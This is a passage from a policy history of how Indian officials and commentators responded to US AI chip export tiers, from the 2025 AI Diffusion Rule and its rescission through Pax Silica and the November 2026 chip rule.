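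But the Canadian reactor also produced the plutonium for the 1974 test, which led suppliers to form the group that shut India out. A supplier who knows this history would want conditions before collaborating, probably including inspections and limits on use. The AI Diffusion Rule imposed both on validated companies. The advice in India's World therefore depends on India finding partners who either have no such worries or will accept its assurances.

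### Who compared the rule with earlier controls

The most explicit comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty came a year after the rescission. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, describes the treaty and the tiers as two systems in which powerful states sorted the rest into categories of trust without their consent. A second-tier country had no forum to contest its classification, no right to an explanation and no appeal. Kumar wants published criteria, a say for the affected states and a review procedure, and admits that this would also be a sorting system. The best available precedent is the modest change made in 1996, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has a broader membership and publishes its control lists, succeeded CoCom, the Western bloc's Cold War export control committee.

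The comparisons did different amounts of work in their authors' arguments.

| Writer or text | Date | Compared with | Advice | What the comparison contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthan | January 2025 | Missile technology controls | Build Indian AI models | Half the evidence; DeepSeek is the other half |
| *Towards techno-strategic autonomy* | Early 2025 | The Cold War | Promote open technology | Mostly a label |
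| East Asia Forum article | March 2025 | Denied reactors and cryogenic engines | Negotiate an arrangement | One sentence, which the advice does not need |
| The Secretariat | About March 2025 | Nuclear and space embargoes | None specific | A possible reason for India's tier |
| Takshashila | May 2025 | The spread of nuclear knowledge | Agree on open standards | Support for the forecast that controls will fail |
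| Sharma and Prasad | After the rescission | Technology denial regimes | Collaborate abroad | The basis of the advice |
| *Heads you win, tails I lose* | Late 2025 | Nuclear Suppliers Group and missile regime | Collaborate, and spread open technology | The basis of one recommendation in three |
| Kumar | June 2026 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Put chip controls under shared rules | A precedent; the legal case rests on the equality of states |

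None of these writers uses the word "apartheid", and a search of Indian newspapers and journals found nobody who applied it to the chip rule. The defence institute MP-IDSA had an obvious opportunity to do so, since its own archival study documents the "atomic apartheid" of 1968. Its February 2025 brief on the rule, by Meghna Pradhan, has a section on "new hierarchies of access", but that section leaves out nuclear history. Perhaps the word was no longer useful. India has traded under an exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rules since 2008, which leaves it badly placed to condemn a system for treating countries differently.

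Commentators outside India also made nuclear comparisons. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary at the Bureau of Industry and Security, said during a visit to the United States Studies Centre in Australia that the Biden administration had judged AI applications to be "as sensitive as nuclear weapons". The German institute MERICS likened the rule to American handling of nuclear technology in the Cold War. Vajiram & Ravi's *Fathoming America's Plan to Manage AI Proliferation* (2025), which summarises a newspaper article by Prasad, Reddy and Panicker of Takshashila for Indian civil service exam candidates, likewise states that the rule treated AI like nuclear technology.

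### How far the nuclear analogy holds

The second tier was a mild and temporary status compared with the classes set by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's cutoff date fixes its classes permanently, whereas the Bureau could have moved India to tier one by amending a list whose stated criteria concerned present conduct. The treaty also determines whether a state may have nuclear weapons at all, while the rule mostly limited the number of chips a country could import, and an agreement with Washington could double that limit.

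The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a closer match than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India never signed and so was not bound by. The group's members hurt India by agreeing not to sell to it, and the AI Diffusion Rule likewise restricted sellers. The group's rules also proved negotiable, although Tellis (2023) notes in *Completing the U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Agreement* that no other country outside the treaty has received the same privilege. India's exemption came 34 years after its 1974 nuclear test and needed the consent of 45 governments, whereas for chips India had to persuade only the US government.

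One government can also change its export limits faster than the 45 that set the nuclear rules. Pradhan wrote about the AI rule again after its rescission, in MP-IDSA's *From Diffusion to Discretion*. She expected conditions based on Washington's trust in each country to outlast the formal tiers, and thought the sudden repeal had left importers uncertain. The magazine Swarajya likewise warned in June 2025 that the repealed rule "casts a long shadow" as a precedent. India's nuclear planners could at least rely on the rules staying the same for decades. Limits that were easier to revise gave India a better chance of improving its rank, but they also made data centres harder to finance.

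The analogy with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is strongest on who decides. In both systems a few states decided which others they could trust, and the less trusted ones had to admit inspectors. A validated Indian company would have opened its records to American officials, while a British company buying chips for use in Britain faced far lighter demands. Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) makes the same complaint about the wider American debate, which affects countries like India though they "have no say in it". The rule was more one-sided than the treaty in one respect. As the magazine Asterisk recounts, the treaty provided for cooperation on civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised, however vaguely, to negotiate towards disarmament. The United States made no promise to work towards ending the tiers.

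The last difference is what the suppliers withheld. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the nuclear comparison puts too much emphasis on weapons. If so, the analogy makes the American rule look more justified than it is. Governments that denied India reactors and heavy water could point to a bomb as their reason. A limit on chips for hospitals, banks and software companies needs a different justification, and an Indian who objects to it on principle has a stronger case than Husain had in 1968.

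## From the White House meeting to the rescission, February to May 2025

Indian officials were trying to get better terms while commentators compared the rule with older embargoes. Agarwal reported on 20 January 2025 that Delhi would discuss the limits with Trump. At the time, officials thought India could manage within them for another year or two. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint cautioned that India would have to prove itself as a US ally to get secure access. That was more than the rule required, since a country could double its cap by giving the necessary assurances without joining an alliance.

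Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission, confirmed in a Financial Express interview with Grover that India was discussing an easing of the curbs with the United States. The interview's introduction calls the mission's datasets platform "upcoming", and the ministry launched that platform on 6 March, so the interview appeared within eight weeks of the rule. Singh's ministry did not tell Parliament about these talks in March or July.

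### The joint statement of 13 February

Modi met Trump at the White House on 13 February, and the two governments then issued a wide-ranging joint statement. *India - U.S. Joint Statement* (2025), published on narendramodi.in, announced a technology partnership called TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology). The Wire's *What Key Issues Are Dropped From India-US Joint Statement* compared the text with the last joint statement under Biden and concluded that TRUST was apparently a new name for an existing technology initiative. That initiative was iCET, the channel through which Indian officials had planned to raise the chip limits.

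The "central pillar" of TRUST was a roadmap for "large-scale U.S.-origin AI infrastructure in India", which the two governments would produce with companies by the end of 2025. It would identify obstacles to financing, building, powering and connecting the infrastructure. The governments would also cooperate on access to AI computing power and processors, and "redouble efforts to address export controls".

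These promises were hard to reconcile with a rule under which the United States would start limiting chip exports to India on 15 May. The roadmap was due more than seven months after that date, and its list of obstacles left out the licence requirement that Washington had just created. A company could have secured money, land and electricity and still been unable to import enough chips.

The conflict affected Indian companies more than American ones. "U.S.-origin" infrastructure could mean a Microsoft data centre or an Indian one equipped with Nvidia chips. As a validated company, Microsoft could have built a great deal in India without counting against the country cap, whereas an Indian company without validated status would have had to compete for a share of the cap. Washington could therefore have kept much of its promise under the existing rule, but mostly through foreign-owned data centres.

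The statement also gave India no exemption. It did not mention the AI Diffusion Rule, the tiers or the cap, and it paired its promise of access to processors with "the protections and controls necessary to protect these technologies". In July 2005, by contrast, Bush had promised to seek changes to the specific laws and international rules that barred nuclear trade with India. Trump promised only to "address" export controls, which did not commit him to relaxing them.

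Another passage commits both countries to countering "unfair practices in export controls by third parties" that exploit those parties' hold over critical supply chains. The obvious target was China. India signed this sentence, which condemns other countries' controls but exempts those of the two signatories. A government that objected on principle to any state rationing technology would have found that awkward.

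### The Carnegie India meeting

On 10 April Carnegie India, the Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment, held a meeting on what the AI roadmap should contain. It was a Track 1.5 meeting, where officials talk informally with people from outside government. Officials from India and the United States attended, along with company representatives, lawyers, members of civil society groups and other experts. The meeting took place during a technology summit that Carnegie India co-hosted with India's Ministry of External Affairs.

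Chaudhuri and Mohanty published the conclusions on 22 April. The American chip executive who warned that about 17,000 newer chips would use up India's cap expected companies to want them for inference (running trained models) and for AI agents, which call a model many times to carry out long tasks. If enough people use AI, a country can need many advanced chips even if it trains few models. Ajay Shah had discussed a different kind of demand in January, when he argued that the limits mattered mainly to companies training new models.

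The participants generally thought the United States should revise the rule in light of TRUST, and did not ask Washington to abandon it. According to the two authors, the rule's purpose of stopping chip trafficking and keeping companies from moving AI training infrastructure to hostile countries "remains sound". The participants recommended basing both the caps and the classification of countries on population, the scale of AI adoption and "friendliness" to the United States. They also wanted simpler requirements, arguing that most of the companies concerned already had safeguards against smuggling.

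India's best argument was its population. The cap of 50,000 chips allowed India about 36 per million people, but it allowed Singapore, with some six million people, more than 8,000 per million. Basing caps on AI adoption would also favour India, though less clearly, because a rich country may use far more AI per person. Both criteria address the objection to the number of chips allowed, and an official could apply them using published statistics.

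Under this proposal, Washington would use its own judgment to decide which countries were friendly. The criterion might have raised India's rank while relations were good, but it would also have exposed Indian data centres to every later dispute over tariffs or Russian oil. Anyone who proposes it has stopped objecting on principle and accepted considerable uncertainty in the hope of a higher rank.

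The conclusions were not an official Indian position. American companies helped shape them, and they open with a complaint about US technology firms' ability to build in India. But Indian officials were present, and the foreign ministry co-hosted the surrounding summit, so the recommendations were at least respectable in Delhi.

Some participants also wanted Washington to declare that export controls should not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The AI Diffusion Rule already exempted these models, but the participants thought a declaration would reassure Indian developers who were building on American models and might otherwise turn to less trusted ones.

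Much of the remaining advice was for India, which would have had trouble installing chips quickly even with unlimited access to them. Participants complained about unreliable power, slow approvals, taxes, telecom licensing and proposed rules that would keep data in the country. They recommended easier loans from public banks for high-end GPUs and a single office to approve data-centre projects.

### The request for parity with allies

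Vice President JD Vance met Modi in India on 21 April. The prime minister's office mentioned strategic technologies among the subjects they had reviewed, according to The Quint. Vance wanted India to buy more American energy and defence equipment and to open its market further. AP's *Vance calls for greater ties with India, hails progress on trade talks* (2025) reports that he also confirmed the terms of reference for a trade agreement.

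The Mainstream's *India is exploring talks with the US to ease the Biden-era cap* (2025) reported that, after the visit, Indian officials were considering new negotiations on GPU imports. Any talks under way since Singh's interview had evidently not settled the matter. The IndiaAI Mission's needs had also grown to more than 33,000 GPUs, about 15,000 of which were to come from a second round of bidding. Those 15,000 alone would have used 30% of the country cap if each matched an H100 in computing power and was imported under an ordinary licence.

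On 27 April the Press Trust of India, citing sources, reported that India was likely to ask for access to American technology on a par with Australia, the United Kingdom and Japan as part of the trade agreement. The request would cover AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, telecom equipment, biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. *India Seeks Tech Parity with US in Trade Pact Talks* (2025), the story as carried by Rediff Money, adds that the commerce ministry declined to comment.

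All three countries that India chose for comparison were in tier one. India may have asked for parity with them because it objected to its rank or because it was concerned about its supply of chips. Parity would also have removed the country cap and most of the licensing. Either way, the request shows that India wanted a better place within the American system of controls, as it had with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption in 2008.

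Australia and Britain had earned much of their access through AUKUS, their security pact with the United States. Ajay Srivastava, founder of the Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, said about 80% of American defence exports to those two countries had stopped needing individual licences in September 2024. He expected Washington to offer India less than full parity because of India's export controls, intellectual property protection, cybersecurity and military ties to Russia. He thought it might propose licences for particular projects, or wider exceptions for selected Indian companies. That would have resembled what the AI Diffusion Rule already offered through validated status.

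Once the request was part of a trade negotiation, the commerce ministry had to consider what concessions equal status was worth, whereas in iCET the argument would have been about trust. India was also using the trade talks to seek lower duties on shrimp, grapes, gems and textiles, while the United States wanted concessions on cars, dairy products, apples and wine.

American supporters of better treatment for India also stopped short of proposing parity. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (8 May 2025) proposed moving Israel and Poland into the most favoured group but keeping India in the middle group with a higher cap. It also proposed scrapping the 7% rule for American cloud companies and telling middle-group countries plainly that they could negotiate a move up.

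The same proposals would have hurt small Indian buyers by cutting the exemption for small orders from about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year to around 300, a limit that would then have doubled annually for three years. The authors feared that smugglers would set up shell companies to exploit the exemption. They also listed what Washington might demand from India if it used chips as leverage in bilateral deals, including lower trade barriers, a shift from Russian to American oil and gas, and a crackdown on chip smuggling.

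### The rescission

India never had to answer such demands, because on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), its Bureau of Industry and Security justified the decision by saying that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

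With that last phrase, the US government adopted the objection to the rule's ranking of countries. The word "downgrading" was fair in India's case, since Indian buyers had needed no licence for these chips before January. But the department did not promise equal treatment. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, said the administration would share American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries", but the statement did not name them. The department planned to issue a replacement rule.

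Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that the US Commerce Department published alongside the rescission. One covered the use of advanced chips to train AI models and, the department said, warned of the consequences of letting Chinese models train or run on American hardware. Another advised companies on how to spot buyers who might divert chips. The third concerned China's own advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend series. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that the changes required companies to do more checks but opened up AI collaboration with countries that the rule would have limited. Indian data centres no longer faced a cap on their purchases, but they had more reason to find out who their customers were.

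The announcement did not remove the rule from the regulations. The department had issued two versions of its statement, one saying it had "announced" a rescission and the other saying it had "initiated" one. It later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that it had only begun the process. At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, GAO issued a decision on 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). GAO found that the rule remained legally in effect and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

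By then one attempt at formal repeal had failed. The Bureau sent a draft to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Bureau formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that nobody had enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rescission removed most of the rule, including its control on model weights, but kept a few technical provisions.

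India therefore remained in the second tier on paper for eighteen months. An Indian company that imported a large cluster was relying on the department's announcement that it would not enforce its regulations. Prosecution was unlikely, but the cap of 790 million TPP was still in the regulations, where a cautious lender could have seen it. The rescission immediately resolved the objection to the quantity limits but did much less to reduce uncertainty.

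### Whose pressure counted

The Commerce Department rescinded the rule in response to "complaints from the tech industry and other countries", according to AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025). The law firm Morrison Foerster likewise describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

The companies had the more direct influence. Outlook Business reported in January that Nvidia called the rule a "sweeping overreach" and that Oracle argued it would hand most of the world market for AI and GPUs to Chinese competitors. They stood to lose sales in every second-tier country. Five days before the announcement, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the administration was under pressure "especially from U.S. companies eager to open up foreign markets". Two of the department's three reasons for the rescission concern harm to American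 business.

Domestic politics also favored rescission. Kessler said the administration rejected Biden's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies", and a new president loses little by cancelling a predecessor's last-minute regulation. The administration had to decide by 15 May, the compliance date. On the day of the announcement, Trump arrived in Riyadh to begin a tour of Gulf states. These states were also in the second tier, wanted far more chips, and had at least as pressing an interest in the rule as India did.

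The same Carnegie article, however, names India and Israel among the partners that objected to their exclusion from the most favoured group. This is the best evidence that India raised its placement with Washington, because its officials did not object publicly. A complaint from the world's most populous country, which Trump had just promised large-scale AI infrastructure, must have made the diplomatic case against the rule easier to argue.

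It is hard to credit India with a larger role in the rescission. Switzerland and Poland received the same relief, whereas India had been preparing to ask for better treatment than most second-tier countries. India had also not yet given anything in exchange, since the trade negotiators had only just settled their terms of reference. American companies and an administration hostile to the rule would probably have ended it without India's help, and it is much less likely that India could have ended it without them.

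### Relief in India, and doubts about what would follow

India Business & Trade reported that Indian cloud companies were relieved. Piyush Somani, chief executive of the cloud company ESDS, said that India's demand for AI had grown more than fivefold in 18 months and that companies needed advanced chips immediately. He also warned against relying too much on foreign cloud platforms, through which Indian data might leave the country. The two points are consistent, since Somani wanted Indians to buy American chips so that they would not have to rent American clouds. Both also suited ESDS, which rents out Indian-owned servers.

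The new guidance caused some confusion. The same article said that American chipmakers would now have to track every shipment worldwide, and an analyst at the research firm IDC discussed whether they might use something like software licence keys. The department's statement gives advice on preventing diversion but imposes no such duty. The Chip Security Act, which was still a bill, proposed compulsory location reporting. The article also reported that the United States would treat any use of Huawei's Ascend chips as a violation of its export controls. The statement now warns only of "the risks" of using them, and Akin Gump notes that the Bureau had issued an updated version by 16 May. Few Indian companies used Huawei's chips, so the change had little practical effect in India.

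Commentators welcomed the repeal with more reservations. Takshashila valued it mainly for India's autonomy. Tejashwini V (2025) made much the same argument in *Trump's AI Gambit*, an article for the magazine Swarajya, and called the second-tier placement "a practical hurdle and a symbolic slight".

Tejashwini V expected American controls to continue in other forms, and disliked the prospect of chips that a foreign government could monitor or switch off. Her advice to India reads as if the tiers were still in place. She advised companies to seek validated status, stop illegal re-exports to Russia and cut their supply-chain ties with China, and the government to allocate scarce GPUs by national priority. A company that only wanted to buy chips needed to do little of this in June 2025, but it was sensible preparation in case the promised replacement rule resembled the old one. In February 2026,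 when India and the United States reached an interim trade deal, Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026) still traced Indian anxiety about chip supplies to the months when India "was almost Tier-2".

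## Chip access after the rescission: Pax Silica, the trade statement and the November 2026 rule

Seven months after the Commerce Department announced the end of the tiers, the United States formed a new group of favoured technology partners and left India out. On 12 December 2025, seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The group aims to secure AI supply chains, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the founding summit without signing, which probably explains why many Indian reports counted nine members.

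Pax Silica set no limits on chip sales, so staying outside did not reduce what Indian companies could buy. But it lowered India's standing relative to Singapore and Israel, which had shared the second tier with India and were now founding members.

### Criticism at home

The opposition Congress party attacked the government the next day. Jairam Ramesh, its head of communications, blamed India's exclusion on a "sharp downturn" in relations between Trump and Modi and said that membership would have been to "our advantage", according to Daily Excelsior's *Cong takes swipe at PM*. Asia Times called the exclusion "a snub of the first order". Ramesh wanted India in the group, so he was objecting to its rank.

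Swain, in *Why India has no place in the ‘Pax Silica’ order*, pointed out that some members depended far more than India on American security guarantees and did not claim strategic autonomy. If Washington had required that kind of dependence, India could not have joined without giving up a central part of its foreign policy. India joined ten weeks later while still buying Russian oil, though this made up a smaller share of its imports by then.

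Syed Akbaruddin, formerly India's permanent representative to the UN, rejected the word "snub" in NDTV's *India's Exclusion From US' Pax Silica Club Isn't A Snub*. He worried that countries controlling scarce parts of the supply chain would write the rules among themselves and protect one another first in a crisis, while companies elsewhere faced delays, paperwork and higher costs. He advised India to build up industries the members needed, such as mineral processing and chip packaging, and then to negotiate from strength, not as "a latecomer seeking exceptions". India was admitted too soon afterwards for new factories to have made the difference.

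Takshashila Institution's *Pax Silica Minus India* (2025) took a calmer view. It guessed that India had declined to join until Washington dealt with its tariffs on Indian goods, and predicted that India would join later, as it had with the Minerals Security Partnership, which the United States formed in June 2022 and India joined a year later. The prediction was right, but the guess that India had turned down an offer has little support. In January, the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced an invitation to join as something new.

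### The invitation and the claim of trust

Gor said on 12 January 2026 that Washington would ask India to join Pax Silica "as a full member" the following month, according to IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, responded at an industry event that India's involvement was "a recognition of the trust" and that it was important for India to be "at the high table", according to an agency report in Lokmat Times, *India's inclusion in Pax Silica reflects strategic trust* (2026). He was speaking partly about a meeting on critical minerals that Vaishnaw was attending in Washington, and he described Pax Silica itself as if it were mainly about minerals.

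MeitY had avoided discussing India's low rank when members of Parliament asked about it in 2025, but it was much more willing to discuss India's status once it had improved. When India signed the declaration on 20 February, the last day of an AI summit in Delhi, Vaishnaw called the signing a "historic event" and said the whole world was looking at India "as a trusted country", according to the Free Press Journal.

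How much trust the invitation expressed is debatable. ITIF reports that the declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, more than the 19 countries in the AI Diffusion Rule's first tier. Eighteen of the signatories had joined after the founding, so Washington was clearly recruiting, and India's entry needs no special explanation.

Bargaining over trade and oil probably still helped. Earlier in February, Trump had removed a 25% tariff he had imposed to penalize India for buying Russian oil. The Wire reports that Gor told journalists at the signing that there was "a commitment" from India about those purchases. India's foreign ministry would not confirm this and said only that India bought from several sources. The sequence fits Takshashila's view that India's absence was connected with the tariff dispute.

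### What members promise and what they get

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is non-binding, as Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, said when it signed. In it, members say they intend to reduce excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers, make investments more secure and act against dumping and other "non-market" practices. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce one another's policies for protecting sensitive technology, which for India include American export controls.

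In return, members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The declaration does not define a trusted partner, give a quantity or mention licences. India also signed a bilateral addendum with the United States, which Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement* (2026) reproduces. In it, the two governments say they intend "to cooperate on development and access to compute and processors for AI", again without giving numbers, and pledge to adopt regulation that favours innovation. None of these commitments prevents a government from refusing India a particular shipment of chips.

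The more concrete benefits have been modest. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, announced Pax Pass, a scheme for members that ship AI goods through Panama. The National (2026) describes it as faster processing for shipments approved in advance. This may save exporters some time, but it does not change who may buy Nvidia chips.

Indian analysts judged the bargain partly by comparing it with the second tier. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, wrote that Trump was "effectively upgrading India" by cooperating with it more closely. That is true of India's standing, but nothing signed in February increased what India could import. The decision in May 2025 not to enforce the cap had already freed India and every other second-tier country from it.

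Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, also saw an American reversal, since the declaration offers access where the rule had imposed licences. But he added that there were no licensing requirements "yet". He wanted the State Department to assure Indians that it would not arbitrarily withdraw American technology once they had adopted it, and he expected India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States. He gave the example of Huawei, which India had kept out of its telecom networks for its own reasons, and thought that any ban on Chinese suppliers in AI would likewise be India's own decision.

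### The February 2026 trade statement

Two weeks before India signed the declaration, the two governments had announced a framework for an interim trade agreement. The White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) covers AI hardware in one sentence, in which the governments promise to trade substantially more technology products, including GPUs and other data-centre equipment.

The sentence did not change any export rule, because a joint statement cannot amend the Commerce Department's regulations, which still contained the unenforced country cap. The statement also could not bind Trump's administration or a later one, because it was only a framework for an agreement the two sides had yet to conclude. The framework soon proved fragile. The main American concession was a "reciprocal" tariff of 18% on Indian goods, and on 20 February the US Supreme Court struck down all the reciprocal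 tariffs.

The statement still reassured Indian companies, for reasons that Business Today set out. They could already buy Nvidia and AMD chips legally but worried that this would change. Data-centre companies borrow money to buy chips and earn it back over several years, so their lenders care about future US policy as well as current rules. Manish Rawat, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, called the statement "a confidence-building signal" that India would not suddenly face controls like those on China. He said it suggested stable policy but was not legally binding. He also thought that any priority in getting chips would come from contracts with suppliers, since the governments had not promised to allocate any.

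In the same paragraph, India said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years, including technology products. If the US administration wanted to reach that total, it had a reason not to block chip sales, though not a strong one. At Yotta's estimate of about $2 billion a year, India's GPU imports would make up only 2% of the total unless they grew.

In the trade statement, India agreed to eliminate import licensing that delayed American information technology goods or restricted their quantity. Indians had disliked the AI Diffusion Rule for the same two reasons, delays and limits on quantity. The statement did not promise to remove any American licensing, and on export controls the two countries agreed only to cooperate.

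With no US cap in force, India's own import duties had become the more immediate obstacle to chip access. The Bharat Digital Infrastructure Association, an Indian industry body, also sought relief from the Indian government. It complained that India charged duties of 20% to 28% on servers containing GPUs, which made renting a GPU nearly 40% more expensive in India than in Singapore or the UAE. It said lower duties could cut the cost of preparing a data centre for GPUs by about 14% (Aryan, 2026, *India, US to ramp up trade in GPUs and data centre infrastructure*).

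Asked on 7 February about the trade statement's sentence on GPUs, Vaishnaw talked about the growth of data centres and investment in them. He said companies had committed $70 billion and that he expected the total to pass $200 billion within months. Much of the money was to come from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which would own the chips they installed. News Arena India's *‘Closely engaged’ with US on IP, electronics* (2026) reports no comment from him on whether the statement protected India from another cap.

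Licensing also remained an issue between the two countries. In May 2026, a year after the rescission, the Indian analyst Mittal (2026) found in *The Unresolved Challenges in U.S.–India Semiconductor Cooperation* that the Bureau of Industry and Security was short of staff and seemed to be taking longer over routine technology licences for partners such as India. She proposed regular talks between the two countries' licensing authorities. She also suggested that they consider a validated end-user scheme, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, to make trade more predictable.

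Mittal also reported a worry in Washington that India might become a second China, acquiring American technology and then competing with the United States. Indian companies denied that they intended to do this. While that worry persists, even a friendly administration has a reason to keep some control over what India receives.

### Takshashila on Washington's "policy mood"

In April 2026 the Takshashila Institution made the fullest Indian case against depending on American goodwill, in a paper on whether the United States should sell advanced GPUs to China. The paper argues that India does not benefit from a world in which access to chips is "contingent on the policy mood of the US administration". Its evidence is the repeated change in US rules on sales to China. In April 2025 Washington banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls, then allowed them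 again in July. In January 2026 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200 if the US government received a 25% surcharge. Such frequent changes make it hard for a country to plan data centres for the next decade.

Pax Silica only partly answers this objection to uncertainty. The paper points out that membership is not the same as "guaranteed access at specific volumes and price points", and urges India to make the terms of its access a priority in negotiations within the group.

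Other parts of the paper are harder to reconcile with membership. It argues that India gains when several countries, including China, have strong AI industries, because a supplier without competitors has little reason to offer good terms. It therefore advises India to be cautious about endorsing American efforts to deny chips to China, and to resist joining any coalition that restricts the release of open-source models. But the declaration India had just signed supports cooperation in enforcing members' technology controls. India can hold both positions while the declaration stays vague, but that would be harder if Washington asked for help with a specific control.

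The argument from competition is much better for models than for chips. Indians can download a Chinese model and run it on American hardware. But the paper rules out Huawei's chips on security grounds, so a thriving Chinese chip industry wouldn't give India a second supplier it was willing to use. The paper's more useful proposal for hardware is that India fund open-source software that lets programs move easily between makers' chips. This would make Indian developers less dependent on Nvidia, though most of the alternatives are also American and subject to the same export controls.

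### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule that formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule and replaced it with narrower controls. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department considers chips more likely to be diverted to unauthorised users. It also covers chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to the IANS report *US targets China's remote access to AI chips* (Prokerala, 2026), recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from the five-country requirement. As under the old rule, an American cloud company in Malaysia can get advanced chips more easily than a Malaysian one.

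India is not on the list, but the provision on Chinese customers appears to apply wherever a data centre is, so an Indian company that rented a large share of its chips to a Chinese firm could still need a licence. Few Indian companies are likely to be in that position.

All five named countries had been in the second tier with India, and one of them was a founder of Pax Silica. The three lists do not show a consistent order of favour.

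| Country | Tier in January 2025 | Signed Pax Silica by 20 February 2026 | Named in the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | One | Yes | No |
| France | One | No | No |
| Israel | Two | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Two | Yes | Yes |
| India | Two | Yes | No |
| Malaysia | Two | No | Yes |

Singapore's case matters most for India because it shows that membership in Pax Silica does not exempt a country from chip controls. Singapore's government replied that it was "a trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. It was discussing the details with American officials, according to Ang (2026), *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Krishnan had also cited trust ten months earlier to explain India's inclusion.

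Indian news outlets mostly covered the rule as a dispute between the United States and China. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) linked it to Trump's approaching meeting with Xi Jinping, as did the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) relied on an American expert, Ryan Fedasiuk, who said the four Southeast Asian countries faced curbs because they had served as transshipment networks. A limited news search found no Indian official or commentator who objected on behalf of the five countries, though governments seldom comment on regulations aimed at other countries.

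Even so, the new controls fell on other large developing countries, so if India believed that no state may ration a general technology, it had an obvious occasion to say so. But it also had reasons to keep quiet. Licensing delays in Malaysia and Singapore might send some data-centre business to India, which had been losing such business to Singapore on price. Protest would also have drawn attention to India's own record, including the reported resale to Russia of servers with Nvidia chips, which an Indian company had imported from Malaysia. And the rule resembled what several Indian critics had asked for in 2025, a control aimed at smuggling that did not also rank every country.

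### Outside the group and inside it

Most of the Indians who complained in December 2025 wanted India to be let into Pax Silica. After India joined, its officials praised the group as a circle of trusted partners and used it to seek firmer terms. At talks on AI models in June 2026, for example, they asked for predictable access. None of the officials quoted in either period disputed Washington's right to choose its partners.

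Joining Pax Silica is weak evidence that India accepts tiers as long as it is near the top. India only had to sign a statement of intentions, which a government might do even if it thought the whole arrangement unfair. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, would have required India to give up nuclear weapons and admit inspectors to all its nuclear facilities.

India also has few alternatives. Bhandari notes that India's computing power comes from Nvidia's GPUs and Google's own AI chips. The government will not use Huawei's chips, and the advanced GPU that C-DAC is developing is not due until 2030. Krishnan said in January that India would buy from "whoever produces the chips" and was not committed to Nvidia. Being willing to switch suppliers gives India some protection against one company's prices, but little against decisions by the US government.

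Dependence on American technology helps explain why India joined Pax Silica, but it is a weaker explanation for why India stopped criticising the ranking of countries. In the late 1980s India relied on an American supercomputer that ran under American guard, yet it kept denouncing the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory. It could likewise have taken American chips in 2026 and still criticised the ranking. India more likely stopped because rank has become negotiable, and a government that expects to move up has less to gain from attacking the system. India could do nothing about the treaty's cutoff date of 1967, but it went from conspicuous absence to membership of Pax Silica in ten weeks.

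## The 2026 US restrictions on frontier AI models

On 12 June 2026, less than four months after India joined Pax Silica, the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models that the American AI company Anthropic had released three days earlier. Indians used Fable 5 over the internet and lost access to it the same day. India's talks with Washington had mostly been about chips, which stay in India once a buyer has installed them.

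### India and Project Glasswing

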